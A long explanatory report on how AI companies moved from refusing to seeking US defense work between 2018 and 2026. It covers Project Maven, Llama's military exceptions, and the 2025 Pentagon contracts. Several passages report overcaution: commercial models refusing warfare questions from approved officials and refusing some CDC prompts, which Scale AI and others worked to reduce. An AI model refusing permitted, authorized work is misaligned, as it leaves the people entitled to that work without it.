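# How Meta and other AI companies moved from refusing defense work to seeking it, 2018–2025

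## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and what companies refused in 2018

Defense work is the supply of technology or services to armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors, whether or not weapons are involved. American AI companies changed their minds about it within a few years. In 2018, after thousands of its employees objected, Google decided to give up a contract with the US Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025). Several developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, later issued written bans on military use of their products. Between January 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened or dropped their limits, and company leaders often gave competition with China as a reason.

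How much the companies changed depends on what they had originally refused, and Google had refused less than headlines suggested.

### Project Maven and Google's part in it

The Pentagon set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. Its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's first job was to have software do the initial review, as Conger and Cameron explained in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that made Google's role public. The software would use computer vision, meaning machine learning applied to images, to identify vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. The Pentagon could also use it to track individuals as they came and went from different places. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using Maven against the Islamic State.

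Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. It worked through the Virginia contractor ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Most of what outsiders know about the deal comes from internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, wrote in the emails that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff it was "only" $9 million. Black also wrote that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits the whole program's budget just as well.

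Black tied Maven to a larger opportunity, the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. This was apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

Accounts of what Google supplied differ. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified footage. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept suggests closer collaboration. A Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google engineers kept improving the product with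 the military, including its user interface, and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

It is still unclear how close any of this came to choosing targets. When a reporter requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon found 5,000 relevant pages and withheld all of them, according to The Intercept (2019).

### The protest

Google staff learned of the Project Maven contract from an internal mailing list about a week before the press did. Gizmodo published the story on March 6, 2018, and Google confirmed the work the same day, as Vanian reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018).

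Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that began by saying "Google should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, 2018). They demanded that Google cancel Maven at once, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Greene had already assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, and that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make it any less risky for Google.

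By April 4 the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Greene held a town hall the following week. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury Over Defense Department* (Meyer, 2018) reports that she apologized for signing the contract before Google had ethical guidelines and promised no more such work until it had them, which fell well short of a promise to stop.

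In May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. It reported that nearly 4,000 people had signed the staff's letter by then, but saw little sign that the company would yield. Academics supported the staff in their own open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which had more than 700 signatures by the start of June.

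Google partly yielded. On Friday, June 1, Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Bloomberg reported in *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By then the letter had more than 4,000 signers. Greene added that Maven had always been an 18-month contract. But in emails nine months earlier, the sales team had treated Maven as the start of something much larger, which makes it hard to believe that the contract was simply running its course. The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) relayed a report that Greene had named the backlash as the reason for the decision.

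The protesters had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but the company kept working on Maven until March 2019 before ending its involvement under the contract. "Google Cloud honors its contracts," it wrote in its account of the decision. In a 2019 email that The Intercept obtained, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

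Google had set a precedent for leaving this way. Meyer recalled that when Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, it said it would honor the firm's existing military contracts and seek no new ones.

### The principles of June 7, 2018

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published the guidelines she had promised. They list seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. One was weapons, along with anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted both clauses on February 4, 2025, as TechRadar noted.

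Just below the list, Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces on other things, and gave search and rescue, healthcare for veterans, recruitment, training and cybersecurity as examples.

It's not obvious that these rules would have stopped Maven. Software that labels trucks for a human analyst is, on its face, a tool for sorting video. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the analyst and the commander do next, and Google had insisted that its part was non-offensive. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could keep the company out of similar programs. The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", a much wider category. The Intercept had also reported on June 1 that Google had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts.

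By mid-October, Google had dropped its bid for JEDI, the contract its sales team had hoped Maven would lead to, because the work would be inconsistent with its AI principles, according to AFP's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018).

| Subject | Where Google stood after the protest |
|---|---|
| Project Maven | Finished the contract in March 2019 and sought no follow-on |
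| Ordinary cloud servers for Maven | Still available, through another contractor |
| AI for weapons | Given up |
| AI for surveillance | Given up only where it violates accepted international norms |
| JEDI | Gave up its bid |
| Cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare, search and rescue | Kept, with a stated wish to do more |
| Other military contracts involving AI | No general promise to refuse |

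Google's written commitments ruled out much less than all defense work. Fortune (2026) later wrote that the revolt had left Google wary of any project to help the defense industry, which may be a fair description of the mood inside the company.

### Microsoft and Amazon stay in

Google's main rivals in cloud computing took the opposite position that autumn. "We are going to continue to support the DoD," Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told a conference on October 15, AFP reported. This position was not new for Amazon. According to Black's emails, the company had competed for the Maven contract, and its cloud arm already handled some of the program's computing.

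Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the company's position in *Technology and the US military*, published on October 26, 2018. He wrote that Microsoft had worked with the Pentagon for four decades, had bid for JEDI and would keep supplying its best technology. Smith granted that AI raised new ethical questions, including about autonomous weapons. But he argued that a company that left the market would have less influence over the answers, and that civilian authorities control the military in a democracy. Employees who objected could ask to move to another team. Smith did not name any military use that Microsoft would refuse.

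Some Microsoft employees disagreed, and earlier that month a group of them had anonymously and publicly urged the company not to bid on JEDI, according to CRN's *Microsoft President On U.S. Military Contracts*. A larger dispute followed over a $479 million contract that the Army awarded on November 20, 2018, for headsets derived from Microsoft's HoloLens, which overlay computer images on what the wearer sees. Employees quoted the contract's aim of helping soldiers "increase lethality" and wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons", according to The Washington Times (2019).

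More than 50 Microsoft workers signed a letter against the use of HoloLens headsets for war on the day it came out, February 22, 2019, O'Brien reported in *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (2019). The organizers soon claimed over 250 signers, a small fraction of the number who had signed at Google. Within days, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *'We do not want to become war profiteers'*.

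The headsets were arguably closer to combat than Maven was, since soldiers would wear them in battle. Yet Microsoft's leaders did not give in to employee protest as Google's had. One likely reason is that the protest at Google was larger. Another is that Microsoft had a long-standing military business to protect, while Google was only starting to build one.

### How many AI workers objected

Four thousand signatures show that the protest was large, but they are little evidence of what people who didn't sign thought. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, tried to find out what AI professionals in general thought of defense work. They had seen the Google protest and the Pentagon's award of the JEDI contract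 to Microsoft in October 2019, over the objections of some Microsoft staff.

Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at companies in six American cities, and 160 (4 percent) responded. They asked whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. When asked for the best reason to avoid such work, 59 percent wrote about causing harm.

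The survey also contained an experiment. Each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it:

- Where the project was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing. With allies involved and a global scope, the figure was 81 percent.
- Where the project was to make US soldiers more effective in battle with augmented reality headsets, much like Microsoft's, 42 percent were willing.

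Across all versions, 64 percent were willing. Among those who read about a battlefield project, the most common response was to avoid working on it.

The 42 percent is only eight people out of 19. Aiken and colleagues also warned that people who answered might hold different views from the great majority who did not, and called the results a first step. None of the hypothetical projects involved drone targeting or autonomous weapons, the uses that had caused the most alarm. A larger survey by the RAND Corporation in 2021 covered some of these uses. It had 1,178 responses, mostly from software engineers, though its response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys.

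I would be cautious about either survey alone, but both found that only a minority opposed Pentagon work outright and that objections grew as the work got closer to killing. The Google signers were protesting a drone program, so their letter is compatible with a workforce that would have accepted much other defense work. Google's principles, which ruled out weapons but allowed cybersecurity and rescue work, were near the middle of that opinion.

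### From declined contracts to written bans

Maven was one project for one customer, and Google could end its part by letting a contract lapse. A language model developer, by contrast, offers a general-purpose model to many customers, who may use it to draft letters, write software or summarize intelligence reports. An army or its contractor can sign up like anyone else, so the developer often has no military project to turn down.

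A developer that wants to keep soldiers from using its model therefore has to write a rule for customers, usually in its usage policy, which sets out what they may and may not do with its models. Google's 2018 principles were instead promises about what Google itself would build. Microsoft's protesters had already asked for something in between when they called on the company to stop developing weapons and to confirm this in a public "acceptable use policy", as Auganix reported in *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019).

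OpenAI and Meta were among the developers that later banned military use in such policies. How well a developer can enforce a ban depends on how customers get the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for violations and cut off an account. Meta put its ban in the license for Llama, a family of models that anyone who accepts the terms can download and run on their own machines, where Meta cannot see how they use them. In both cases, the developer wrote the rule alone and could change it without waiting for a contract to expire.

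## Meta's opening of Llama to national security agencies

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, the numbers the model had learned in training. To use them, people had to accept the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibited, among other things, using the model for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The policy's list of examples began with military uses, warfare, nuclear industries, espionage and anything covered by US arms export rules.

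Meta probably meant the clause to ban even harmless military uses, such as an army clerk having Llama summarize leave requests, though it could be read as allowing them because they put nobody at risk. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta discusses another item on the same list, the operation of critical infrastructure. It says an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone could get hurt. If Meta reads the military item the same way, the clerk is breaking the rules.

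### Why Meta could not enforce the ban

Anyone who breaks the policy also breaches Meta's license, such as the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. But Meta cannot see how people use a model after they download it, according to its FAQ. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that users can also retrain the model for purposes Meta never intended.

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had adapted Llama for military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had taken a mid-sized version of Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military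 dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne jamming.

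Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". She was right, but the policy had not prevented it. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT was significant. She called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into most models. The comparison is misleading because the Chinese researchers already had a base model from Meta, and adapting a model takes far less data than building one.

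Meta made a better argument in a statement quoted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024). The company called one outdated Llama model "irrelevant" given that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies, or faster. Some members of Congress were not reassured. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report as a reason for export controls on American AI.

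### The announcement of November 4, 2024

Three days after the Reuters story, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies supporting them. Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partners:

- **Cloud and software companies:** Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake
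- **Consultancies and established contractors:** Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte, Leidos and Lockheed Martin
- **Newer defense technology companies:** Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI

Much of the work Clegg described was routine. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI's project was much closer to combat. It was adapting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg justified all of this largely by arguing that American open-source models needed to become the world's standard before China's did.

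Despite the timing, Meyer thought the announcement was unlikely to be a response to Reuters, since Meta could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a few days. Details from the partners support this. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced the same day that more than 40,000 of its employees were already using its Llama-based text tool. Scale AI had been preparing its military model over the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), and described the model as a collaboration with Meta. So Meta had apparently been helping to build a military version of Llama for months while its published terms banned military use. It was still citing those terms against the PLA days before the announcement.

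Soon afterward, a Meta spokesperson said the company would also share Llama with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to a news report carried by Deccan Herald.

### Exceptions to an unchanged rule

Meta kept its ban in place when it opened Llama to US defense agencies and contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had "granted approval" to them for uses that its policy still forbade, and the report in Deccan Herald called the move an exception.

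The military clause was still in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* on the company's website in August 2026. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, has a longer version of the clause that also covers activities subject to US laws on biological and chemical weapons. Neither policy exempts any government, but Meta invites government agencies and their partners to email a request if they want to use Llama in a prohibited way, and promises in its FAQ to consider each case.

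The rule is as strict as it was in 2023 for everyone without permission, but those with permission seem to face few limits from Meta. Clegg listed no military use that agencies had to avoid. He wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law, and pointed to a declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. Meta now chose which governments could use Llama for defense work, and largely let them decide what that work would be. Any further conditions would be in private agreements.

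### Defense Llama

Scale AI, a company best known for labeling data to train AI, launched Defense Llama on the day of Clegg's announcement. The model is a version of Llama 3 for people planning military or intelligence operations. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) gives the example of a planner who wants to know how an enemy might attack an American base and how to prepare for it.

Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that ordinary commercial models were unsuitable because they refused to discuss warfare, even with approved officials on the Pentagon's secure networks. He thought it sensible that developers trained models not to discuss the subject with the general public. But a model might tell an officer in the middle of an exercise to "seek a diplomatic solution", he said, and the officer would "slam the laptop closed".

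Scale AI used two common methods to change this. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model further on examples of the answers it should give. The training material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model toward responses that people prefer. For this, the team used the intelligence agencies' style guides, because officers had little confidence in answers that sounded like social media posts. Scale AI also wrote tests of military knowledge and terminology for such models, according to its *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*.

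This is much the same work that the Chinese researchers had done on Llama 2, except that Scale AI had Meta's approval. An ordinary user who tried it with Llama 4 would face an additional restriction, because Meta's policy for that model also forbids users to remove safety measures deliberately.

Defense Llama runs only inside Donovan, Scale AI's platform for government users. By launch day, some people in the military's combatant commands had access, though Tadross would not tell DefenseScoop which units or classified networks were involved. He showed the reporter Defense Llama next to another commercial model and asked both which munition would destroy a hardened structure while sparing a nearby civilian facility. The other model declined with an apology. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered factors such as the hardness of the target and its distance from civilians. Tadross expected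 tools like this to let fewer headquarters staff sift more information and reach decisions faster.

Experts were much less impressed by a similar exchange on Scale AI's website. In the advertisement, a user asks which JDAMs an F-35B fighter could drop to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little collateral damage. (A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one.) Defense Llama is shown suggesting three bombs of 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) put this to specialists in munitions and targeting, who found several kinds of fault:

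- **The facts were wrong.** Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said that the answer misidentified a warhead and that the US arsenal has no 500-pound penetrating bomb.
- **The question was a bad one.** By specifying a JDAM and the destruction of the building, the user had already excluded the weapons usually chosen to limit collateral damage. The user had also given no information about the building except that it was concrete.
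- **The process was missing.** Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that a team of experts normally settles on a targeting decision together, and that the choice of bomb is only one part of limiting civilian harm.

N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought non-specialists would be in the most danger because they would be less likely to question the errors.

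A Scale AI spokesperson told The Intercept that the image merely illustrated that a customized model can respond to military questions, and called it "ridiculous" to treat the image as real output. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment.

Scale AI's defense is reasonable, because the experts were judging an advertisement, and their verdict is weak evidence about the model that officers use. Bryant was also sure that no American targeting unit was choosing weapons this way. But the objection to the question applies to more than the advertisement. Scale AI had set out to make the model refuse less, and a planner who asks a bad question may be helped more by a request for more information than by a confident answer. DefenseScoop's demonstration suggests that the real model's answers included at least some of the missing considerations.

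### Headsets, a commission and more allies

Meta had mostly left defense work with Llama to other companies, but in May 2025 it took on some itself. Meta and Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, announced that they would jointly build headsets and other wearable devices for soldiers. According to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025), the devices would draw on Meta's virtual and augmented reality research, its Llama models, and Anduril's command software, Lattice.

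The partnership reunited Meta with Palmer Luckey, who had sold it his headset company, Oculus, for $2 billion. Facebook, as Meta was then called, fired him in 2017, and he co-founded Anduril the same year. In February 2025 the Army gave Anduril control of the headset program that Microsoft's employees had protested in 2019. Bort noted that a company that wanted to enter the military headset business would therefore probably have to work with Anduril.

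Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he was "proud" to help bring the technology to American service members. The companies had funded the work privately, according to ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military*, but had also submitted a joint proposal to the Army for the program's next phase. Later that year, Anduril won a $159 million prototyping contract, with Meta as one of several partners, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*.

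On June 13, 2025, two weeks after the headset announcement, the Army Reserve swore in Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as a lieutenant colonel. He joined Detachment 201, a new unit of part-time technology advisers, together with Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. The commissions were personal and placed no obligations on the executives' companies, but they created a potential conflict of interest, since Bosworth would be advising an army to which Meta hoped to sell headsets.

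In September 2025, Meta extended its offer of Llama for defense use again, to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, wrote that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries. He also confirmed that the Five Eyes countries and their contractors had had access since late 2024, and described a pilot project with the Army on using AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. He did not explain how the European offer fits with the Llama 4 policy, which withholds the model's multimodal versions (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the EU.

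The same month, the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, added Llama to the AI tools it supports for use across federal agencies. Llama is free, so the agency had no price to negotiate, and its job was mainly to check that the models met federal requirements.

### How far Meta got

By the summer of 2026, the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment had tested Anduril's first headset prototypes, which include glasses made with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril did not think the design was right for night use and was changing it. The company planned to deliver 170 prototypes of the next version and expected that the Army might choose a product in fiscal 2028.

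The Army may well choose another company's smart glasses. Anduril's rival Rivet had a larger prototyping contract, worth $195 million, and the Israeli company Elbit had one for $120 million (MIT Technology Review, *Inside Anduril and Meta's quest to make smart glasses for warfare*, 2026). By October, Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes (Terrill, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, 2026).

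Llama's place in the headset is also uncertain. Anduril wants soldiers to give spoken orders, which a language model would turn into commands for software and drones. MIT Technology Review found that Anduril was testing Llama, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for this. In one use Anduril envisions, the system would recommend a drone strike, which the normal chain of command would have to approve.

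Meta did less well in direct deals with the Pentagon. It was not among the four AI developers that received contracts in July 2025 or the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May 2026. But the military had more access to Llama than these lists suggest, since Defense Llama was already running on classified networks in 2024. Because Meta gives the model away, an agency can get it through a contractor, and the contractor gets the money. Scale AI, for example, announced a Pentagon deal worth up to $100 million in September 2025. Meta had some interest in that deal because it had bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

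Meta has since moved to a new family of models called Muse, only some of which are open-weight. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in August 2026, then promised five days later to publish them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). In October it released Muse Wonder, which it presented as a model for running personal and professional agents, for tasks such as insurance claims (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*).

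It is unclear whether the defense offer extends to these models. Clegg and Kaplan offered agencies Llama, and Meta's FAQ invites requests for exceptions only for Llama. Kaplan had presented Llama's great advantage for sensitive work as a government's ability to download the model and run it without sending data through an outside AI provider. Closed weights would remove that ability.

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model designed to run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 license on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license with no clause against military use, so under its terms neither the US Army nor the PLA needs an exception from Meta to use the model.

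## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their rules and signed with the Pentagon

Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted the governments it chose. Anthropic similarly wrote exceptions into its contracts with government customers. OpenAI and Google instead changed their published rules.

| Company | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" use | From January 10, 2024: no general ban on military use, but still no developing or using weapons |
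| Anthropic | No weapons work, disinformation or malicious cyber operations, for any customer | From June 2024: selected agencies may analyze foreign intelligence. By January 2026: Pentagon users may also conduct offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | From February 4, 2025: no list of forbidden applications |

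### OpenAI narrows its ban to weapons

OpenAI's old usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave military use as an example. The company dropped those words without announcing it. The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company had wanted rules that were easy to remember. He later added by email that it hoped to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and that the new policy would give it "the ability to have these discussions". The second explanation is more convincing, since the old ban was already easy to understand.

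OpenAI may not have enforced that ban strictly. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it, and customized versions of ChatGPT on its site suggested that military staff were already using the chatbot for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. She considered it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

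On October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) described how it decides which national security projects to accept. Its product policy and national security teams assess each proposal against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI gave mild examples, saying that the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to reduce paperwork and that future projects might involve logistics, translation or the study of civilian harm. It did not mention any outside reviewer, or any kind of project that the usage policy would allow but the four values would rule out.

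Six weeks later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, later Meta's partner on headsets, to improve defenses against drones. OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's data about drone threats and would quickly combine information from many sources to help operators detect, assess and respond to incoming aircraft.

The response might be to shoot down the drone. In January, Felix had said that OpenAI barred anyone, including the military, from using its technology to destroy property or injure people. The company now said the partnership complied with its policies because it did not involve systems designed to harm others. So OpenAI was interpreting its rule as a ban on attacking people, but not on destroying machines.

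Some OpenAI employees objected in internal messages seen by The Washington Post. They asked how the company could be sure that Anduril's systems would not be used against aircraft with human pilots, and one complained that it was playing down the implications of working with a weapons manufacturer. Managers replied that the work was limited to defensive systems meant to save American lives. The dispute was much smaller than the protest over Project Maven, and the partnership went ahead.

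### Anthropic's exceptions and Google's deletion

Anthropic's general usage policy restricted activities rather than types of customer. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude, its family of models, for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Agencies could, for example, look for covert influence campaigns or early signs of military action. The bans on weapons work, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

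On November 7, 2024, three days after Meta opened Llama to defense agencies, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Palantir would run the model in a system approved for secret information. Like Meta, Anthropic was reaching the military through an established contractor.

By January 2026, Anthropic had expanded its exceptions to let Pentagon users on partners' platforms use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon. From the start, the terms for Pentagon users had banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into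 Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so it relied on the military to comply.

Of the three companies, Google changed its written rules the most. In February 2025 it deleted the whole list of AI applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. It replaced the list with a promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Because many weapons are legal, Google no longer had to argue that a military project was "non-offensive", as it had with Maven.

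### The contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of several steps, for combat, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025).

Much more came out in September 2026 with The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet had sued for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They had also agreed to several kinds of collaboration:

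- The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI, and could share data for testing models.
- The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and would comment on its AI strategy. Google would also report on how adversaries were using AI.
- Engineers and policy experts from all four would join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated crisis.
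- The companies would help forecast the risks of coming models.

Google had also worked closely with the military on Maven, but that was a project with a single purpose. Under the 2025 contracts, the developers became advisers on how the armed forces should use AI in general.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that companies had a conflict of interest when they judged the dangers of their own products. That is a reasonable worry, though few outsiders know enough about unreleased models to assess their dangers instead.

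Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, went further, describing engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers clearly show close collaboration, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies were building. They list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" as areas for improving models, and the last of these could include supply drones as well as armed ones. The government blacked out its descriptions of the items it later added to the contracts.

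An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, allowed its engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The government completely redacted the amendment's section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified work, which may include one.

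### The dispute over refusals

Civilian agencies also ran into the kind of refusals that Scale AI had trained out of Defense Llama. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix this.

Two of the released papers suggest that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply a model that seldom refused. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one version of the contract, labeled P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording, which the Pentagon had proposed. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon said the final contract did not include it.

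There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document, signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government appear to accept version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

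OpenAI could still be right if the two sides revised the text and kept the label. It concedes that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, so the only dispute is whether OpenAI agreed.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

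Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

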